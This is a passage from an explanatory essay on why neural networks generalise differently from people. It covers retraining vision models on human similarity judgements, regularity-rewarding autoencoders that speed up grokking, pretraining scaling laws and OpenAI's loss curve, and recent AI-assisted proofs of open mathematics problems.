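Vision networks are fairly good at placing similar breeds of dog close together, but worse at grouping things into broad categories. One network placed lizards near some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this using people's odd-one-out choices from the THINGS dataset. An earlier version of the paper (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) has a long supplement with control experiments.

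The obvious method is to retrain a network on the human choices themselves. When the researchers tried this on two networks, it nearly always made them worse at learning new categories. There are 4.7 million choices, but they concern only 1,854 pictures, and the networks overfitted them. The researchers therefore used a "teacher" network to extend the human data to many more pictures:

1. They took SigLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with captions, and fitted a table of weights that transforms its representations to predict people's choices, including how divided people would be. Its agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the ceiling of 66.7%.
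2. They used the transformed representations to sort 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and calculated how likely the teacher was to consider each pair the most similar.
3. They retrained other networks, the "students", to give the same probabilities. A penalty on large changes to the weights helped the students keep what they already knew.

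If the teacher gives the three pairs in a triplet the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the student gives them q₁, q₂ and q₃, the student's error is

p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + p₃ log(p₃/q₃)

Suppose the pictures show a lizard, a fish and a fern. The teacher gives a probability of 70% to the pair lizard and fish, 20% to lizard and fern, and 10% to fish and fern, while the student gives 30%, 50% and 20%. The error is about 0.34, and it would be zero if the probabilities matched. Training reduces the error by moving the student's representation of the lizard towards the fish and away from the fern.

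Retraining made the networks' choices much more like people's. A new test with 473 participants included some triplets of objects from three different categories. On these triplets, the networks agreed with the majority of people 35–57% of the time before retraining and 66–69% afterwards. Individual participants agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal language model, scored 61%.

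### Effects on new categories and shifted images

To test generalisation, the researchers froze each student and trained a simple classifier on its representations. With one labelled picture per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. In one of the largest gains, a network became 2.7 times as accurate at recognising pet breeds.

The effects on shifted images depended on the kind of shift:

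- Unfamiliar subcategories: a classifier might learn "dog" from dalmatians and schnauzers, then have to recognise poodles. Every network improved on all four tests of this kind.
- Misleading photographs: ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong and people find easier. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points, and by up to 9.5 points in the main comparison.
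- Distortions and artwork: average gains were only 1.8 points for noisy, blurred and otherwise corrupted pictures, and 1.4 for drawings, sculptures and the like. SigLIP students got slightly worse on both, and the newer SigLIP2 gained little or nothing on shifted versions of ImageNet.

Larger networks benefited more from retraining. With ten labelled pictures per category, the average gain was 2.4 points for a network with 22 million weights, 6.3 for one with 87 million and 8.3 for one with 305 million. On unfamiliar subcategories, the largest of the three did worst before retraining and best afterwards, so greater size helped these networks with this kind of novelty only once their training included information about broad categories.

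Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't give people the same classification tasks, so it is unclear how much of the generalisation gap the retraining closed.

### How much did the human judgements contribute?

The gains could come from the human judgements or from the rest of the procedure. The students kept their design and size, but they now learned from SigLIP's similarities. SigLIP had learned from a vast collection of captioned pictures, so these similarities contained information that a student trained only on ImageNet lacked.

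Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this by repeating the procedure without fitting the teacher to human choices. Most of the improvement in learning from one picture remained, so most of it came from the teacher's other knowledge and the method of retraining. Fitting the teacher to human choices gave better results in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset, but the differences were much smaller than those between the original and retrained networks.

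The control also changed the representations, but in a less human way. In the one student the researchers compared in detail, the human-adjusted teacher moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together, while the unadjusted teacher moved them further apart, apparently because it gave more weight to colour and style. Where the two versions differed about similarity, every participant in a follow-up study agreed more often with the human-adjusted one. One-shot accuracy differed little between the two methods overall, so a more human organisation can't explain most of that gain.

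Human judgements may matter more for unfamiliar subcategories. Even SigLIP improved on those tests when the researchers retrained it on similarities from its own human-adjusted version, which could hardly have taught it new facts about pictures. A student that started from random weights and trained only on the triplets did about as well as the pretrained students on two of the four tests.

However, those tests take their pictures from ImageNet, as the triplets do. The retraining had probably taught the students that poodles resemble dalmatians before the classifier was trained on dalmatians, so the poodles were new to the classifier but not to the network. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from the triplets having covered the tested breeds. A stricter test would use breeds left out of the triplets.

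Random triplets gave substantially worse results than triplets with two pictures from one cluster. Choosing the pairs by ImageNet's own category labels worked as well as using clusters. Much of the useful information may therefore be about which pictures belong together, rather than the finer details of how similar people judge them to be. Category labels are also human concepts, but they are cheaper to collect than similarity judgements, and most vision networks already train on them.

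### Networks that disagree with people and still learn well

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) compared 491 vision networks with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. They found that the networks least like people were not the worst at learning from few examples, as would be expected if such learning required human-like representations. The study didn't change any network's representations, but it tests a prediction that the representation thesis might seem to make.

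Their theory imagines a teacher, Alice, who describes an unfamiliar object to a learner, Bob. She can only answer questions such as "is it more like a cat than a car?" Suppose Bob's representations disagree with hers on a share ε of such questions, at random. Each answer then gives him at most this much useful information, in bits:

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The number of answers he needs is proportional to 1/C:

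| Disagreement | Useful information per answer | Answers needed, compared with full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 times as many |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 8.4 times as many |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 times as many |
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 |

If Bob knows that he disagrees with Alice 90% of the time, he can reverse all her answers and be wrong only 10% of the time. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, in which learners do well if they agree with the teacher very often or very rarely, and badly in between.

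The networks' results had roughly this shape, both for learning from a few examples and for recognising shifted images. For the latter, the average accuracies of three groups of five networks were:

| Test pictures | Most human-like networks | Networks closest to the average | Least human-like networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading photographs | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
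| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Some of these differences reflect how good the networks were overall. After Sucholutsky and Griffiths controlled for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the correlations between robustness and distance from average alignment were only 0.11 to 0.24. Alignment predicted one-shot learning better, accounting for about 20% of the variation. This link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures people had judged.

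The theory is a doubtful explanation of the observed U. In the theory, the worst case is 50% disagreement, the level expected if a network's similarities were unrelated to people's. In the experiments, the bottom of the U was at the average alignment of the 491 networks, which need not correspond to 50% disagreement. The least aligned networks' similarities may not have been reliably opposite to people's. Design and training could also explain part of the pattern, because every network in one family, BEiT, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples.

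Whatever the reason for their success, those networks are counterexamples to the claim that good generalisation requires human-like similarities. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment is "often a sufficient, but not necessary, condition". The claim that alignment isn't necessary is better supported than the claim that it is often sufficient, because a correlation can't show that making a network more human-like would improve it.

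The tests also favour human-like networks to some extent, because people chose the categories. A network that already groups pictures as people do has less to learn when the task is to tell chairs from tables. Sucholutsky and Griffiths expect this advantage to disappear in fields such as protein folding, where human representations may not suit the problem.

### Rewarding regular activity

Another approach helps a network organise its concepts without using human judgements. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak, Lehman and Stanley describe "unified factored organizers", which are meant to make ordinary training produce tidier representations, like those of the Picbreeder networks. Lehman and Stanley also worked on the skull experiment.

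The organiser is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. It can rebuild a regular pattern more accurately than a patchwork. For a network that draws a butterfly, each training step works as follows:

1. The program records how active a hidden unit is at each of the picture's 65,536 pixels, and does the same for every other hidden unit.
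2. It rescales each unit's activity to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise the main network could lower the reconstruction error just by making all its activity weaker.
3. The autoencoder squeezes each unit's pattern into two numbers and rebuilds it. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original pattern and the rebuilt one.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the main network's weights to reduce a combined error:

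   total error = task error + λ × reconstruction error

5. The autoencoder then adjusts its own weights, but for each unit it learns only from the quarter of the pixels that it rebuilt best.

The last step stops the autoencoder from adapting to irregular activity, so the main network has to become more regular. λ sets the strength of this pressure. For the butterfly, λ was zero for the first 1,000 steps so that the network could start learning the picture, and then rose gradually to 0.1.

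To see the trade-off, suppose one set of weights has a task error of 0.010 and a reconstruction error of 0.40, giving a total of 0.010 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.050. Another set draws slightly less accurately, with a task error of 0.012, but has a reconstruction error of 0.10. Its total is 0.022, so it is the better solution under the training objective.

A second version of the organiser compresses the activity of a whole layer at one pixel, instead of one unit's activity at every pixel. This version is more practical for large problems because its input doesn't grow with the number of possible cases.

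Both versions produced butterfly networks whose hidden units were visibly more symmetrical than those of an ordinarily trained network. The results depended on the random starting weights, though. The two networks that Sheppard and colleagues chose as successful examples drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately, and they differed from the original Picbreeder network. With the first version, many hidden units were regular but redundant. The reward may discourage a unified representation, because patterns are easier to compress into two numbers if they look alike.

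### Faster generalisation in modular division

The butterfly has no unseen cases, so Sheppard and colleagues measured generalisation with division that wraps around at 97. In this arithmetic, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. They trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and counted the steps until it grokked the task, meaning it solved at least 99% of the other half.

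For comparison, they trained the same network without an organiser, both with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is known to speed up grokking. They also tried organisers that compressed either the activity of hidden units or the network's attention, meaning how strongly it draws on each earlier position in the problem. The table gives the median number of steps over eight runs with different random seeds:

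| What the organiser compresses | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no organiser) | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| One attention link, across problems | 8,000 | 11,000 (6 of 8 runs succeeded) |
| A layer's attention links, for one problem | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| One hidden unit, across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8 succeeded) | no median (1 of 8 succeeded) |
| A layer's hidden units, for one problem | 31,000 | 66,000 |

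The fastest organiser made the network generalise in about 12 times fewer steps than weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the network generalised in 114 times fewer steps with the organiser than without it. The training problems and the main network were the same in each comparison, and the autoencoder received only the network's own activity, so it added no information about division. In this respect, the experiment is much better controlled than retraining a vision network with a teacher.

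The size of the speed-up is uncertain. The counts leave out the work of training and running the autoencoder. Sheppard and colleagues also chose the organisers' settings by trial and error, and set weight decay at a level that made the network generalise reliably after about 100,000 steps. Stronger weight decay might have narrowed the difference. The networks without an organiser also learned the rule, reaching 99% in the end, but they took longer.

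It is also unclear how much the speed-up depends on a learned model of good representations. An autoencoder with fixed random weights made the network generalise up to three times faster than weight decay alone. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that its narrow bottleneck pushes the network to treat all the problems in a few shared ways. But with another fixed autoencoder, seven of eight runs failed to generalise within the 150,000 steps allowed. Autoencoders that learned from all the network's activity gave speed-ups of 1.2 to 2.6 times. Those that learned only from the parts they rebuilt best were always faster, so the way the autoencoder learns does seem to matter.

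Other methods can speed up grokking without rewarding any particular representation. Sheppard and colleagues cite Lee and others, who amplified the slowly changing part of the gradient in a different set-up and reported a speed-up of about 13.6 times without weight decay. Faster generalisation alone therefore does not show that representations were the obstacle. The evidence would be stronger if, among runs with the same settings, those whose activity became regular soonest also generalised soonest.

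Modular division suits the method unusually well because one rule determines every answer. Ordinary language and knowledge include many exceptions and isolated facts, and a strong pressure towards regularity might make a network learn them poorly, much as it blurred the butterfly's body. Sheppard and colleagues didn't test the method on language models or shifted data. The current method also requires fixed-length inputs in which each position always has the same role, and ordinary text doesn't have this structure.

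They suggest that organisers may be most useful where data are scarce, but every division experiment used half of the possible problems. One could reduce that share until an ordinary network never generalised, however long it trained. If a network with an organiser still generalised, its better representation would have made up for some of the missing data. That would help explain how people might generalise from fewer examples.

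### Better structure and human likeness

The two methods improve different properties, and calling both results "better representations" can obscure the difference. The retrained vision networks treat the same things as similar that people do. The organisers reward regularity, and nobody has compared their results with human concepts.

Two networks can have the same similarities between inputs even when only one of them represents concepts separately. Of the two networks described earlier that copy a pair of digits, one has a separate unit for each digit and the other has units for the digits' sum and difference. For the inputs 10 and 11, the first network's codes are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the second network's codes are (1, 1) and (2, 0). The cosine similarity is 0.71 in both networks, and they also agree on every other pair of inputs that has a defined similarity. They would therefore choose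 the same odd one out from any triplet of such inputs. Training on similarity judgements can't by itself make a network separate its concepts, because both designs get the same score.

Conversely, the network that adds numbers as angles on a circle has well-organised representations, but they bear little resemblance to human ones. If organisers help large models, those models might also develop well-organised concepts that are unfamiliar to us. That would support the claim that representations affect generalisation, but not the stronger claim that they have to approximate human concepts.

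Two other approaches also try to give representations more structure. Disentanglement encodes independent properties, such as an object's shape and colour, in separate parts of the representation. Object-based representations give each object in a scene its own set of numbers, so that a network could reuse its code for a red block wherever the block stands. Both build in some prior knowledge, because either a person or the training objective has to determine what counts as a property or an object. Better generalisation could therefore come from this knowledge as well as from the added structure.

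Later layers can mix separated parts together again, as happened in some of Redhardt and colleagues' networks, so an intervention on one layer may do little to improve generalisation.

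## What more compute and data have done to the gap

The largest improvements in how networks handle new cases came as companies trained general models with more computing power, more data and better methods, not from experiments on the networks' representations. These gains are the main evidence for the scale thesis.

### Sutton's lesson and the scaling laws

The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the thesis its best-known defence in the essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over seventy years of research on chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers repeatedly made quick progress by building human knowledge into their programs, but general methods of search and learning that could use growing computing power later outperformed them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, add that the basic methods for training deep networks existed in the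 1980s but became effective only in the 2010s, with larger datasets and faster parallel processors.

If the lesson applies to concepts too, nobody needs to work out how a network should represent "inside" or "symmetric", because a general learner with enough experience will find a representation that works. A representation designed by hand would eventually limit what the learner can do. This is the strongest form of the scale thesis, because its supporters can agree that representations matter and dispute only that people have to design them.

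The main quantitative evidence comes from scaling laws. A network's loss is its average error on data that it didn't train on. As engineers increase the training compute C (the number of arithmetic operations), the loss L roughly follows a power law:

L = a × C^(−k)

Researchers estimate the constants a and k from smaller training runs. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite early experiments on images, language and sound in which k was between 0.07 and 0.35. If k is 0.07, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.07), or about 0.85. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.07), or about 20,000 times as much compute. If k is 0.35, halving the loss takes about seven times as much.

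Text is partly unpredictable, so a model's loss on it can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Magic, a company that trains coding models, published figures in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that may show the effect of this limit. On research papers that its models hadn't seen, the loss was 0.527 with about 10²¹ operations, 0.463 with 10²², 0.407 with 10²³ and 0.383 with 10²⁴. The first two increases in compute each cut the loss by 12%, and the third cut it by 6%. The slowdown could also have a simpler cause, such as runs that weren't exactly ten times apart in compute.

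### From lower loss to new abilities

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two claims that people often conflate. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law of compute. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge as the loss falls. The weak hypothesis is easy to test and has been well supported. For example, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But loss would matter little if it had no connection with what models can do.

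The usual argument for the strong hypothesis is that good prediction requires understanding. Sutskever made this argument to Patel in 2023, saying that a model can't predict the next word well enough without understanding the reality behind the text. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) develops the point in an imaginary debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer says that the most efficient way to compress a physics textbook is to understand the physics. The sceptic replies that gradient descent did the compressing, and that having the result doesn't make the model good at compressing anything else, just as knowing more physics than Plato doesn't make a modern reader more intelligent than he was.

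That reply matters for the generalisation gap because a model can use stored explanations wherever they apply, but may have to find a new one for a truly unfamiliar case.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's own objection is that the strong hypothesis can't be falsified. Its defenders expect new abilities to appear but don't say which ones, or at what loss, so no result would count against them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made much the same complaint about OpenAI's latest figures, saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

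The way models are scored may also make some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work by Schaeffer and others in which jumps in arithmetic skill disappeared under a different measure. Suppose a model has to get all five digits of a sum right and has the same independent chance of getting each digit right. As that chance rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the share of correct sums rises from 3% to 17%, 59% and 95%. The rise from 17% to 95% looks like a new ability emerging, even though accuracy on each digit improved gradually.

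### What "scale" now covers

In 2020, scaling a language model mostly meant training a bigger network to predict more text. That stage is now called pretraining, and people who credit "scale" for recent progress may mean any of the following:

| Source of improvement | What it involves | Effect on pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | a larger network, more text, or both | lowers it |
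| Reinforcement learning | the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score | little or none |
| Computation at answer time | longer reasoning or more attempts, with the weights fixed | none |
| Better algorithms and data | more learning from the same pretraining compute | lowers it |

Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it. If he is right, many failures that looked like missing concepts were failures to use concepts the model already had. That would explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's score on unfamiliar games tripled once it could keep its own reasoning. But reinforcement learning changes the weights, so it could also build concepts that pretraining did not.

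All four sources of improvement still rely on networks trained by gradient descent, so a defender of the scale thesis can count them as scaling. But the thesis rules out less as the definition of "scale" widens. If scale includes any better algorithm, a new method of forming unified concepts would also count as scaling, and the scale thesis would no longer conflict with the representation thesis.

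### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published some of the best public evidence about pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of the company's base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not trained further. Pachocki defends a modern form of the scale thesis, arguing that most of AI's specialised techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor on a huge amount of data.

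His measure is log-perplexity. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability p that it assigned to "chocolate", and takes −ln p. The average over many words, or pieces of words, is the log-perplexity. Reversing the logarithm turns a loss back into a typical probability for the correct next piece. The losses below are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026):

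| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct next piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

GPT-3.5 and a model that does original mathematics differ by ten percentage points. The average doesn't show where the gains fall, since most pieces of text are easy and a few depend on following a long argument. Pachocki's last range partly answers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, because it specifies a loss in advance. But it doesn't specify the abilities expected at that loss, so almost any impressive result would seem to confirm it.

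The evaluation group METR analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate and takes about one at the new. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimates of the speed-up range from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

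OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code. After GPT-4, it also changed how its models split text into pieces, which could distort comparisons with older models if OpenAI didn't correct for it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. The blogger thezvi, who reports both worries, thinks Ord could be right but doubts it.

The period when pretraining loss was flat is more informative about generalisation than the period when it fell steeply. As thezvi points out, pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which OpenAI's models improved enormously. Nearly all of that progress came from later training and longer reasoning. Loss has since fallen suddenly, but Techkoll reports that two broad indices of capability show no matching change in trend in early 2026. METR's researchers suggest that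 models also differ in how well they use a long answer, so ability can grow while loss stays flat.

A highly capable model can still have a high loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that one could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to every word containing that letter.

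### Who gets the credit

Jared Kaplan led OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws in language models and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, he writes that large-scale reinforcement learning produced large gains in ability with almost no change in loss. People tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

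In Patel's 2023 debate, the sceptic estimated from scaling curves that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ operations, a billion times more than 10²⁶. He was wrong about the outcome, because AI now writes such papers, and it got there without a billionfold increase in compute.

Magic's figures show that better methods can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss. Its model matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, at predicting private code with about one forty-eighth of the training compute. This is a company's account of its own product, but the difference would still be large if the figure were somewhat exaggerated.

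Better data may matter more than better network designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of network designs and public text collections typical of different years from 2019 to 2025. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The newer collections were larger, but their makers had also filtered them, in some cases with a classifier trained to predict which pages would help. So part of the apparent effect of more data comes from people choosing what a network should learn from. Patel and Han warn that filtering may help large models less, because they have spare capacity. They also think the main value of newer designs was to make very large training runs possible, which their small models couldn't reveal.

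That last point makes it impossible to divide the gain exactly between compute and algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company uses 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, with better algorithms. Matching the 2026 model with the old algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ operations. The total gain is therefore tenfold, of which compute seems to explain a factor of 3 and algorithms a factor of 3.3. But on the 2025 compute budget, the new algorithms would have been equivalent to only 2.5 times as much compute. The remaining factor of 1.3 appeared because the new algorithms work better at a larger scale, so it is due as much to the added compute as to the algorithms.

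The effect of later training is easier to separate from that of better prediction. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 open reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Among models whose base versions had the same loss, scores were 6.9 points higher for each later year of release, while the best open models' scores rose 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress (range 35% to 75%) therefore seems to come from something other than better prediction. Release date can reflect many changes at once, and closed models may differ.

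The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. The writer suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speedups.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. It found no speed-up on the fourth, WeirdML, where a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on such conditions. One exception out of four is thin evidence, but it is what one would expect if reinforcement learning mainly widened the range of tasks models had practised. It is harder to explain if reinforcement learning had given models generally better concepts.

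### Problems nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics test AI systems on questions whose answers can't be in their training data. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. The previous record for a single year was four, and fewer than 32 were resolved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

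In one case, a model overturned what specialists had assumed. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps for n numbers, and computer scientists had long built other results on the hypothesis that no method could achieve a smaller exponent. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams reduced the exponent to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model found the proof, and they simplified and strengthened it. For a list of a million numbers, the smaller exponent alone saves about 1% of the steps, so the result has no practical use yet. The result matters here because a model that repeated the consensus in its training data would have got the answer wrong.

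Another model, Fable, helped refute the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. Roughly, the conjecture says that if polynomial formulas stretch volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, other polynomial formulas can undo them. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that anyone can check the counterexample very quickly, but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

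djbinder found no evidence that AI does well mainly on problems that a single counterexample can settle. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 did not rest on a single example either. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来"雪崩式"加速* (2026), mathematicians at Anthropic worked with Claude to write it out in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

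### How new is a new proof?

These proofs rule out the crudest form of the lookup-table argument, because a table can only return answers that someone has already written down. They leave open the subtler form, in which a model combines familiar steps. Mathematics suits this kind of novelty because the rules of logic stay the same, the question is clear, and a checker can reject every wrong attempt. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, by contrast, the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

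Human mathematicians also combine familiar steps, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks couldn't do this reliably. If a system finds a proof with thousands of steps, each combining known ideas in a way nobody had tried, it has handled compositional novelty far beyond "jump twice". Critics who call this mere recombination need to explain what else human discovery involves.

Two things weaken the proofs as evidence about concepts. First, a solver with only a small chance of success on each attempt can still succeed eventually if it can retry until a checker accepts the proof, and we can't tell from the published successes how many attempts failed. Second, because one mistake can ruin a long argument, a modest gain in reliability at each step could produce a sudden wave of proofs without any new kind of thinking.

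The other is how much the training data covers the surrounding field. djbinder's ranking favours problems that papers mention often, which have the most related work for a model to learn from. If models solved hardly any equally difficult problems with almost no literature, the proofs would be better evidence of how much mathematics the models had learned than of how well they handle unfamiliar problems.

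At least on this kind of task, people no longer generalise better than machines. Very few people could have found any of these proofs, and those who might have found one had years to do so.

### Changed and unchanged minds

Patel has changed his forecasts the most. In 2023 he gave 70% odds that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together lead to human-level AI by 2040, and 30% that the sceptic was right. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of the results in mathematics.

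Sutskever seems to have moved the other way. He argued in 2023 that good prediction brings understanding, and said in late 2025 that models generalise far worse than people. Both can be true, because a model could understand a great deal after reading most of the internet and still learn much less than a person from any one page. He also made the later remark before the wave of proofs and before GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people.

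Leading models now score above 95% on all three versions of Chollet's ARC puzzles, at least with a harness that preserves their reasoning, so ARC is no longer evidence that they can't handle unfamiliar puzzles. That result doesn't refute his principle that a high score may reflect only practice, and WeirdML is a small example of why the principle is still useful.

Other sceptics have objections that higher scores don't settle. Melanie Mitchell is concerned with how models reach their answers, not whether they do. Marcus regards Astra's symbolic notes as support for his view that networks need symbols to reason well. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. His forecast is about work and is compatible with any view of concepts.

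Much of the public debate is about a different question from the representation thesis. Patel forecasts when AI will match experts, by any route, whereas the thesis is about why networks and people have handled new cases differently. His forecast for 2030 and the thesis could both be right.

### Two ways to the same score

A simple formula shows why high scores can't decide the matter. Let c be the share of test cases that the training data effectively cover, and suppose that a model gets all of these right. Let g be its accuracy on the rest. Its score is then

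score = c + (1 − c) × g

A model with 95% coverage and no ability to go beyond it (c = 0.95, g = 0) scores 95%, the same as a model with 50% coverage that gets 90% of the remaining cases right (c = 0.5, g = 0.9). More compute and data can raise the score by increasing c, g, or both. If only c grew, the gap would close on that test but reappear on cases outside the model's coverage. If g grew because the network formed better concepts, scaling would have worked by producing the change that was needed according to the representation thesis. The image networks that saw more combinations of shape and colour are an example of this second case, since their codes became additive as their accuracy on new combinations rose.

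If g rose without the networks' concepts becoming more humanlike, that would count against the thesis. Vision research gives hints of this, since the best models caught up with people on strangely distorted images but still made different mistakes. Outsiders can't examine the concepts in the strongest language models because the companies keep the weights private.

OpenAI could run an unusually good comparison because its base models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss, while later ones up to GPT-6.2 have a much lower loss. Before and after further training, researchers could measure how much of the same internal computation each model uses to add pencils and to add chickens, and test its accuracy on new cases. If the shared computation stayed constant while accuracy rose, better concepts would not explain the improvement.
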